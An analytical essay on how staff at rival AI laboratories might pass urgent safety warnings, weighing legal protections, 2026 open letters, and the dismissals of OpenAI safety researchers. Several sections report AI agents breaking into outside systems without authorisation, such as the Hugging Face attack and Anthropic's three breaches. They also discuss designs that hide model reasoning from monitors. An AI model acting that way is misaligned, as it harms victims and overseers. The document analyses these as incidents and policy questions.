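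Regulation FD mainly concerns people who speak for the company, and an employee who breaks a duty of confidence by phoning a friend is not speaking for it. Insider-trading law is the greater danger to both the employee and the friend. If the friend hears that a leading model has escaped and sells shares before the public knows, the SEC may investigate the friend for the sale and the caller for the tip. The caller would generally be liable only if she benefited from the tip, but courts have counted a gift of information to a friend who trades as a benefit. A friend who receives a warning should not trade in the shares of any company it concerns until the news is public.

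Most technical warnings, such as notice of a flaw in one version of a file-sharing program, would not affect a share price. But investors could be very interested in an unexplained escape by an unreleased model a few weeks before a stock market listing.

### A Friday evening

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco sees an agent use an unknown flaw in a workplace messaging program to read files it should not have reached. It is Friday evening, and she knows Anthropic uses the same program. The situation is realistic. In October 2026 thezvi reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely mainly on the messaging program Slack, and that red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software.

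The table compares five people or groups she could tell. The delays show how long it might take before somebody at Anthropic can act. They are rough estimates, except for the official deadlines discussed below.

| Whom she tells | Legal risk to her | Protection | Likely delay for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own security lead | Very low | SB 53, if she reasonably believes the risk is catastrophic | Hours if OpenAI agrees to pass it on, otherwise days or never |
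| A friend at Anthropic | High: dismissal and a claim for breach of contract, perhaps a trade-secret suit | Almost none in California | One to several hours |
| An outside evaluator | Moderate if OpenAI has authorised the contact, high if not | No US law in the first table names evaluators | Hours to days, if the evaluator may pass it on |
| A regulator | Low if she meets the legal tests | Strongest outside the company | Days or weeks, possibly never |
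| The public | Very high | Almost none in California | Minutes, but attackers hear too |

Her security lead is the obvious person to call first. The lead can confirm the flaw, contain the agent and contact the program's maker, and the researcher breaks no confidence by reporting the flaw to the lead, because that is part of her job. She should immediately ask for permission to warn Anthropic, since a lead busy with OpenAI's own systems may not think of it until Monday. SB 53 also makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel, but the law requires only monthly updates to the person who used it, which is too slow to help on a Friday evening.

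Calling the friend at Anthropic is probably the fastest way to reach the company and the most dangerous for the researcher. The researcher could reduce the risk by naming only the product, the version and the feature to switch off, without mentioning the agent or what it was doing. The existence of a flaw in another company's program might not be OpenAI's trade secret, but she learned of it through confidential work, so OpenAI could dismiss her for the call, however carefully she worded it.

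An outside evaluator such as METR may understand the danger within minutes. Its agreement with OpenAI might allow it to receive the information but not to share it with Anthropic. By one account, a researcher can also lose her job over contact with evaluators. KJZZ quotes Mikita Balesni as saying that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies that this was the reason, and Balesni denies sharing its intellectual property.

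SB 53 would protect her in telling a regulator only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the flaw created a specific danger on the scale the Act requires. An agent attacking computers without oversight is a kind of danger the Act covers. Whether it could cause $1 billion in damage would depend on how many companies used the program and what the agent could reach. The trade-secret immunity requires her to suspect a violation of law, and she may have no reason to suspect one if the agent stayed inside OpenAI's network.

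OpenAI itself could take much longer to report the incident. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which here means until the Saturday two weeks later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, which here means by six o'clock on Saturday evening.

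Neither deadline may apply. A critical safety incident under the reporting rules is one of four things:

- theft, alteration or other unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

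If the agent read some files and hurt nobody, only the last could apply, and only if it had deceived OpenAI. A thief could copy all of OpenAI's model weights without triggering either deadline if nobody died or was injured and no wider catastrophe followed.

A report to California might not help Anthropic either. The Act lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention other developers. It exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The researcher may do better to report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which works with software makers to fix flaws and can alert other users. CISA is also a federal authority, so a report to it could qualify for protection under SB 53.

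The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people professionally connected to AI providers, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. For a report sent on a Friday evening, that means waiting up to 11 and 20 days, if there are no public holidays. Feedback on what the office has done can take three months, or six in exceptional cases.

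Even where European or British law might protect her for telling the public, she would struggle to argue that doing so was reasonable while the software maker still had a chance to fix the problem.

If her security lead agrees to the call, the researcher can involve her friend at almost no legal risk. She can ask the friend who is on duty at Anthropic and have the friend vouch for her while the lead sends the details. If the lead refuses or can't be reached, CISA is probably the best alternative, though it may be slower than the friend. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who found the same flaw could also claim protection under section 43C for telling the software maker directly, if she reasonably believed that the flaw was the maker's responsibility and endangered somebody's safety.

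## February to September 2026: open letters, private chats and the agent incidents

Employees of rival AI companies signed two large open letters in 2026, and some also discussed safety in encrypted chats and at private dinners. In the same months, AI agents got into computer systems without permission, so people at one laboratory had urgent warnings to give people at another. The letters and chats show how quickly staff at competing companies can act together. The incidents are the best available test of whether those staff also pass on confidential warnings.

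### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking the leaders of both companies to refuse the same demands. They believed the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

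Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by 5:30 p.m. in California on 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. A blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. If that is right, the total more than tripled in about two days. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March.

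The signers were a small fraction of each workforce. Google's 573 signers were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees at its parent company. OpenAI's 93 signers were about 1% of its workforce, which Axios put at fewer than 10,000.

The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company or political group. They verified the signatures but let signers stay anonymous in public, and about half did in the early count. The letter is weaker evidence of personal ties than it first appears, because hundreds of people who have never met can sign a letter that outsiders post online and journalists publicise. Some Google employees also acted without anyone from another company. The Decoder reported that more than 100 who worked on AI wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits on its Gemini models.

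The letter did not keep the companies together. Within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune reported that OpenAI seemed to have accepted terms Anthropic had rejected. The signers had told each other their views but had not shared what their employers were about to sign, which was presumably confidential and would have been much more useful to Anthropic's negotiators. In March, employees of rival companies supported Anthropic again in a court filing they signed in a personal capacity.

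### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that companies and countries faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Before publication, employees were circulating the text at OpenAI and Anthropic and sharing it with people at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*, which relayed a Bloomberg article. A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), saved on the day of publication, has 1,134 entries. Five days later the total was 1,324, according to Willison, so about 86% of those who had signed by early August had done so by the end of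 the first day.

| Letter | Count on | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | 26 February | (not invited) | Over 40 | Over 160 | (not invited) | Over 200 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | 28 February | (not invited) | 93 | 573 | (not invited) | 666 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | 533 | 330 | 191 | 62 | 1,134, including 18 from elsewhere |

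Gathering so many names this way shows that a message can spread widely through these companies without an official announcement. Such a message is also hard to keep secret, as Bloomberg knew about the petition before it was released. The leak did not harm the petition, but it would be unsafe to spread a warning about an unfixed software flaw this way.

Support was strongest at Anthropic. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who divided signers by LinkedIn headcounts and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signers include staff from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

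Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape this letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei signed it, and Anthropic publicly supported it, so it was not a staff revolt. Signing carried little risk for most employees of these two companies, which is probably one reason why 76% of the signers on the first day gave a name. In 2024, four of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter had stayed anonymous. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had criticised that letter for breaking colleagues' confidence, but he signed this one, which revealed nothing confidential.

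The organisers evidently knew more about the signers than they published. They listed anonymous signers by employer, and an OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name but the organisers had preferred his pseudonym. This is some evidence that they checked identities, though it doesn't show how thoroughly.

It is harder to tell how fast staff organised the letter. OpenAI had disclosed only the week before that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and staff could have put the letter together within days in response. But Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). OpenAI also helped with the letter's wording, so people may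 have been preparing it for weeks.

John Schulman, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. An opinion is common knowledge when people hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A laboratory that would slow down only if its rivals did needs this assurance. A public list of names provides it better than a private call between two friends, which nobody else learns of. A private call is better for a technical warning, which needs to reach only the right recipient and often has to stay hidden from everybody else.

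OpenAI also could not easily dismiss 330 people for signing a text that it had helped to write. Someone who phones a rival about a failed training run acts alone, without hundreds of colleagues who have done the same.

### What the names reveal about personal ties

The July list shows some of the ties between the companies. At least four of the ten people who wrote the 2016 and 2017 papers on AI safety signed it: Amodei, Chris Olah, Schulman and Jan Leike. So did Bowen Baker of OpenAI and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had both advised on the 2025 paper about reading models' reasoning.

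Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, two of the seven safety staff who had left OpenAI by late August 2024 without a reported destination, both appear as Anthropic employees on akrolsmir's copy of the list. Their moves could have created as many pairs of former colleagues across the two companies as Leike's and Schulman's, though some of the people who had stayed at OpenAI had probably left by 2026.

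The signatures show only that the signers agreed with the same text in the same month, not that they talk to each other. But the list could help someone with a warning find the right person, because it gives the job titles of many signers, including a member of OpenAI's security staff and several people who work on AI security at Meta. A safety researcher who knows only other safety researchers could use it to find someone closer to the people who can patch a server.

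The list cannot show whether someone who wants the government to prepare for a slowdown would listen to confidential information from a competitor or report the call to their own company's lawyers.

### Encrypted chats and private dinners

The best evidence of private contact comes from a New York Times article of September 2026 that The Irish Times republished. A dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described conversations in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise people to raise awareness of AI's risks. Nine of them said employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, to discuss what to do. Many of those who gathered agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly.

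It is unclear from the article whether staff from the three laboratories met each other or met separately within each company. Only a joint meeting would be direct evidence of ties between rivals. The private dinners are slightly more suggestive of contact between companies, since colleagues can talk at the office, but they also meet elsewhere to avoid their managers.

Six of the dozen said workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Two said some people joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private chats about AI safety they had joined. These counts don't measure how common such activity was, because employees who agree to speak to a newspaper about such conversations are more likely than others to have taken part in them.

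*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, another edition of the same article by Isaac and Conger, adds that The New York Times had seen messages from a group chat among Anthropic employees. This makes the account more reliable, because it does not depend only on people's memories. It also shows that a member of the chat, or somebody close to one, was willing to show the messages to a journalist, and encryption does not stop recipients from doing that.

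The conversations in the article are about the speed of development, people's fears and how to influence executives. Nobody in it describes getting technical details from another laboratory. But the reporters were writing about a protest, and an employee who had passed on a trade secret would have had good reason not to mention it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Many of those messages were reactions to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was a link between the two companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates his announcement to Monday 7 September, while the Times dates it to Tuesday 8 September.

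"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race to build the technology first, because they believed no rival would handle it as responsibly. He asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

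Some of his former colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that week that AI companies needed to slow down, and on 11 September Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would "kill us all". Employees of all three laboratories had spoken out within four days of Coxon's post.

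That is fast, but they didn't need to know Coxon or each other because they could all read the same post, which had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios. The private chats probably mattered more before the post. One Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," which suggests that his colleagues had been sharing similar worries with each other for some time.

Coxon's post warned about the industry's direction. The reported passages contained nothing that another laboratory could use that night to protect itself. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's managers might be suspicious of an urgent call from OpenAI, even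 if the researcher who took the call trusted the caller.

About two days after his post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, it had begun as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She urged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. Such a group could in principle keep a list of emergency contacts at each laboratory. But its reported aims concern employees' power over their own companies, and a warning sent through it would still need somebody's permission.

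Some researchers seem able to influence their company's decisions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also claimed some credit for moving OpenAI away from resisting regulation. A company spokesperson replied that what OpenAI saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

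A warning passed through a personal tie is most likely to fail when the friend who receives it has to persuade someone in charge. A sought-after scientist who can influence political donations could probably get an executive to consider stopping a training run. Most safety researchers have less influence, and OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that autumn showed that there were limits to what it would tolerate from staff.

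### The incidents and their delays

The agent incidents put people in a very different position because they involved facts that a company had not yet published, and other laboratories ran similar tests and could have had the same problem. The table lists the main cases, with "not confirmed" where no date is reliable enough to use in calculations.

| Case | When it happened | When the company found it | When those affected were told | When the public was told |
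|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already reported the attack on 16 July | By 26 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Not confirmed, perhaps by 23 July | Two organisations by 30 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 4 August, by the institute |
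| Meta's and Google's cases in tests run by the firm Irregular | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | After OpenAI's disclosure |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not confirmed | 10 September, when the Australian government heard | Not confirmed |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public within another six days, so at most 15 days after the attack began. For Anthropic, 91 to 120 days passed between the earliest breach and publication, depending on when in April the breach happened. In the Medicare case, the government heard about the incident 84 days after it happened. That period includes however long it took to notice the incident, so it does not show that anyone knew and kept quiet for 84 days.

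A personal tie can shorten only the time between a company discovering a danger and the news getting out. A call from OpenAI on the day of discovery would have warned a rival at most six days earlier. If Anthropic discovered its breaches on about 23 July, a call that day would have warned a rival seven days earlier, but the earliest breach had already gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

Six or seven days could still matter a great deal to a laboratory running the same kind of test. But most of the delay, particularly at Anthropic, came before anyone there could have warned a friend at another laboratory. Anthropic reported on 30 July that the two organisations it had reached had not detected the activity either. It wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

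The strongest case in this episode for what a personal tie might have achieved is a call in late June. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not understand what it meant until July. If OpenAI had understood the alert in June and someone had told a friend at Anthropic, Anthropic might have searched its own records almost four weeks before 23 July. At least one of its breaches had already happened by then.

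The table also shows that Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the organisations its models had broken into. A personal contact there would have been useful, but friendships between safety researchers at AI companies are little help when the victim is a business in another industry.

### What made each company look

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The timing suggests that the announcement helped OpenAI find the cause, though OpenAI's internal records could have led it there anyway. There is no public sign that an employee of another laboratory told OpenAI the cause.

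Anthropic is the most interesting case because it acted before it said anything in public. On 23 July it halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. That was three days after OpenAI identified its agents, in the same week as OpenAI's announcement, and a week before Anthropic published its own findings.

Anthropic's staff may have read the news about OpenAI and stopped similar tests while they checked their records. Or Anthropic may have already found at least one of its own breaches. Reuters describes the pause as a response to those breaches, which fits the second explanation, but a short news report may simplify the order of events. A friend at OpenAI could also have told someone at Anthropic what to look for. All three explanations fit the dates, and all three could be true.

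The public explanation needs the fewest assumptions. OpenAI's disclosure was major news, and any competent security team that ran similar tests would have asked whether its own models had done the same. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach were not the source, because they had noticed nothing and had not contacted Anthropic. The UK institute's report came out on 4 August, too late to explain a halt in July.

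If anyone at OpenAI sent a private warning, it would have been most useful between 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, and its public statement later that week. A phone call in that time could have given Anthropic a small head start or technical details that OpenAI left out of its announcement, but outsiders would not be able to see either.

A shared contractor is a more likely private route for warnings in the cases that followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the lab's three breaches to an error in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic had reviewed the breaches with Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, which was also investigating separately. Meta's and Google's cases arose in tests that Irregular ran. Once Irregular knew that a test for one customer had gone wrong, it had an obvious reason to check its work for the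 others.

If Irregular told Meta and Google before 30 July, two of Anthropic's rivals learned of the danger privately, perhaps within days. That would be an important example of an urgent warning, but it would have depended on commercial contracts and need not have involved friendship. Meta and Google could equally have asked Irregular to check after reading Anthropic's announcement. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the dates of Irregular's messages to its customers.

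A contractor has advantages over a friend because it can contact each customer officially, knows which tests they have in common, and can change a faulty set-up itself. Its agreement with one customer may forbid it to name that customer to another, but the warning does not need the name. The contractor only needs to tell the other laboratory that a particular kind of test may have reached real systems and that the laboratory should check its logs.

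The rest of Anthropic's halt shows how long information can stay inside a company when outsiders don't need it to protect themselves. The company stopped external evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its own. On 31 August, 39 days after the halt began, it announced that external testing had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) still reported the pauses as news at that point. Anthropic employees' friends at OpenAI may have heard earlier, despite the antitrust risk of discussing a pause.

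### How much the silence proves

Staff at these companies can take a public position together within days. The July letter is the best evidence that personal ties helped, because staff passed it around privately before it was published. However, the companies' own support makes it hard to say how much the employees achieved by themselves.

For a confidential technical warning there is no documented case among these laboratories in this period. How much weight to put on that depends on how likely such a warning would be to become public. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee of one laboratory privately warned another in July. If such warnings have a 20% chance of becoming known within a few months, finding no trace of one lowers the estimate only to 44%:

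(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If 80% of warnings became known, the same silence would lower the estimate to 17%. These percentages are invented, but the first situation is closer to reality, since both sender and receiver would have had legal reasons to keep quiet. A warning that worked would leave even less to report, because it would have prevented the accident.

Petition organisers, by contrast, want publicity, so practically all successful petitions leave a public record. Counting two famous letters against zero known private warnings therefore exaggerates how much more often people organise petitions than warn someone privately. It is still reasonable to conclude that private warnings are harder, but more because they carry legal risk and must reach one particular person than because no examples are known.

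The closest counterexamples all differ in important ways from a private warning between friends. OpenAI and Anthropic told each other about weaknesses in their models in 2025, but with both companies' permission and after planned tests. The Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had already published. The Signal messages about METR's inquiry at OpenAI were private and sensitive, but they went to an outside safety researcher, and nothing public shows that they carried a warning to a competitor.

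The dates on which Irregular contacted its customers, and Anthropic's internal messages from 20 to 23 July, would settle much of this. If those messages show that a security engineer began the review after reading OpenAI's announcement, the personal ties added little in the week when they had the best chance to help. If they mention a call from someone at OpenAI, that would be the first documented case of a personal tie carrying a warning, and it would be worth finding out whether the caller had asked for permission.

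## September to December 2026: the dismissals at OpenAI and the rules proposed since

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating whether they had leaked information to a researcher outside the company. Neither side has said that any of them warned a rival laboratory. But the case gives anyone considering such a warning some indication of how OpenAI reacts to private contact with outsiders.

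### From a proposal to an investigation

The dispute grew out of a disagreement about how to build models. In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and a group at OpenAI that included Balesni had each proposed that companies avoid such designs. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted, Balesni discussed his group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Greenblatt and all three dismissed researchers had signed the 2025 paper on readable reasoning.

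Greenblatt had another reason to talk to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI let METR carry out a limited inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and METR hired Greenblatt, who had publicly called for an investigation, to help it read the agents' logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

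Greenblatt therefore had three roles at once. He had written a proposal that Balesni said he had permission to discuss. He was a METR contractor whom Korbak had to help, and an outsider from whom OpenAI wanted to keep its model designs. A question about why an agent's reasoning was hard to follow could have involved him in all three roles.

METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, about six weeks after the attack. Jacob Coxon, who was still at Anthropic, found the report shocking and resigned days later. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood in, but Coxon, who worked for a rival company, could not read their account of the failure at OpenAI until it was public.

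On 1 September The Information claimed that a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's latest model, more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the article's source. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms, which may already have put its security staff on edge.

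About a week before the dismissals, the security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees. It asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators thought Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to read his Signal messages with the researchers. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. OpenAI later summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

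### The two accounts

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by The Indian Express, it wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The statement did not identify the information or explain how they had mishandled it. OpenAI added that it had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in public. KJZZ reported that the company also accused the three of breaking its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and described itself as "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

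The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee denying they were the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had talked to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

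Korbak and Balesni suspect their safety work was the real reason for the dismissals. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The public evidence can't establish whether that was the managers' motive. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree with the letter's recommendations, but this is only weak evidence against it, because managers can share a goal and still resent employees who push for it.

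The investigators suspected that the researchers gave secrets to Greenblatt and that he gave them to The Information. The researchers deny giving him secrets, and he denies giving any to The Information. He told the Journal that he takes confidentiality very seriously and never shares such information with reporters. OpenAI's statement of 9 October did not accuse anyone of being the article's source, and it did not need to, because an employer can dismiss someone for giving secrets to an outsider even if the secrets never reach a newspaper.

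Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told nobody what was in it and reported the error at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

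The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests.

| Subject | What neither side disputes | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with Greenblatt | Korbak and Balesni were in touch with him, partly on Signal | Whether they went beyond what OpenAI had authorised or shared any secrets |
| METR's inquiry | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR | What, if anything, was wrong with how he did it |
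| The executive's email | Wang had access to the inbox | Whether she broke a rule that justified dismissal |
| The article on Astra | OpenAI investigated a leak after it appeared | Who the source was |

Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for the dismissals. The spokeswoman replied that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But the deleted messages might have shown whether Balesni and Korbak had kept OpenAI's secrets out of their conversations. Without them, it is harder for OpenAI to prove a breach and for the researchers to clear themselves.

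Someone sending an urgent warning to a rival would also have to choose whether to keep a copy. The copy would let her show later that she disclosed only the name of a faulty program and the feature to switch off, so she should keep it if she had permission to send the warning. But it would also prove that she made contact, so without permission she would be strongly tempted to delete it.

The best argument for OpenAI's strictness concerns what was leaked. If a design makes a model more capable and harder to monitor, competitors who hear a warning about it also learn that it works. Some might copy it, which is close to the race Pachocki feared. A safety researcher could accept this argument without caring about OpenAI's profits. But Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build such models, and they can hardly do that without discussing, at least in outline, what they would be giving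 up.

Balesni may have had permission to discuss the subject with rivals. According to Scripps News, the letter described his "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep models easy to monitor. The phrase could mean work across OpenAI's own departments, but if it means work with other companies, OpenAI dismissed someone whose duties included the kind of contact that an urgent warning requires.

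A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He and OpenAI disagreed about whether the document was sensitive. Two such disputes in two and a half years suggest that OpenAI and some of its safety researchers disagree about what can be shared outside the company, though outsiders can't tell whose view was more reasonable.

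### Whether colleagues have become more afraid

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. If he is right, the dismissals reduced the chance of a private warning by much more than losing three people would have on its own. But his account is second-hand, he is in a dispute with OpenAI, and neither he nor the Journal said how many colleagues were afraid.

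The way OpenAI handled the dismissals makes his account plausible. It gave almost no details, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private. That is fair to the people concerned, but if OpenAI had announced, for example, that an employee had sent a particular file to a particular person, everyone else would have known what to avoid. Without such details, a cautious researcher may avoid every outsider. In their letter the three wrote that employees were "unclear on where they stand". Wang added that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours about the three.

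There is some evidence on the other side. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. It also questioned more people than it is known to have dismissed, so talking to the investigators did not automatically lead to dismissal. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and made his warning public, so the dismissals didn't silence everyone. But he was leaving anyway, so his case is weak evidence of whether current employees would risk a private call.

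Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR. METR had hired Greenblatt by the time the Journal's article appeared, so it evidently either did not share OpenAI's suspicion of him or did not think it serious enough to matter. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, which is understandable because it needs OpenAI's cooperation.

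Authorised contact between OpenAI and outsiders may therefore be growing while private contact shrinks. OpenAI's staff may tell METR and other evaluators more in official meetings, while a researcher who used to message a friend at Anthropic may no longer dare to. This matters little if staff can use the official meetings to warn outsiders within hours. But if every warning has to wait for a report, outsiders may take weeks to learn of a danger that a researcher could have described to a friend in ten minutes.

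California sued OpenAI that autumn, in the week the company announced the new agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that number. The case gave OpenAI's lawyers another reason for caution because, like the private antitrust suit, it could turn employees' messages to friends into evidence. It could also reveal what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other in July.

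### Written rules for talking to outsiders

Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and the letter called for "well-defined internal procedures". He was asking about auditors, but a similar rule could cover an emergency call to another laboratory. It would have to settle in advance:

- which facts an employee may disclose without further approval, such as a product's name, the affected version and the feature to switch off
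- which people at the other laboratory may receive them
- which phone line or app to use, and whether to keep the messages
- who can approve anything more detailed at night or at a weekend

The main benefit is that people would know before an emergency what they were allowed to do. In the earlier example, ten frightened employees each had a 2% chance of passing on a warning, so the chance that at least one would do so was 18%. If a rule they trusted raised each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10). These percentages are invented, but they show that a rule could help a great deal even if each person remained unlikely to pass on a warning.

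The rule would also protect the company. A researcher with approved wording is less likely to blurt out a training recipe under pressure, and a security team that knows which calls are legitimate can concentrate on the others. Employees could show a written approval instead of relying on an executive to remember a conversation. Balesni's dispute with OpenAI is partly about what the company had authorised, and a dated message listing the permitted subjects might have prevented some of it.

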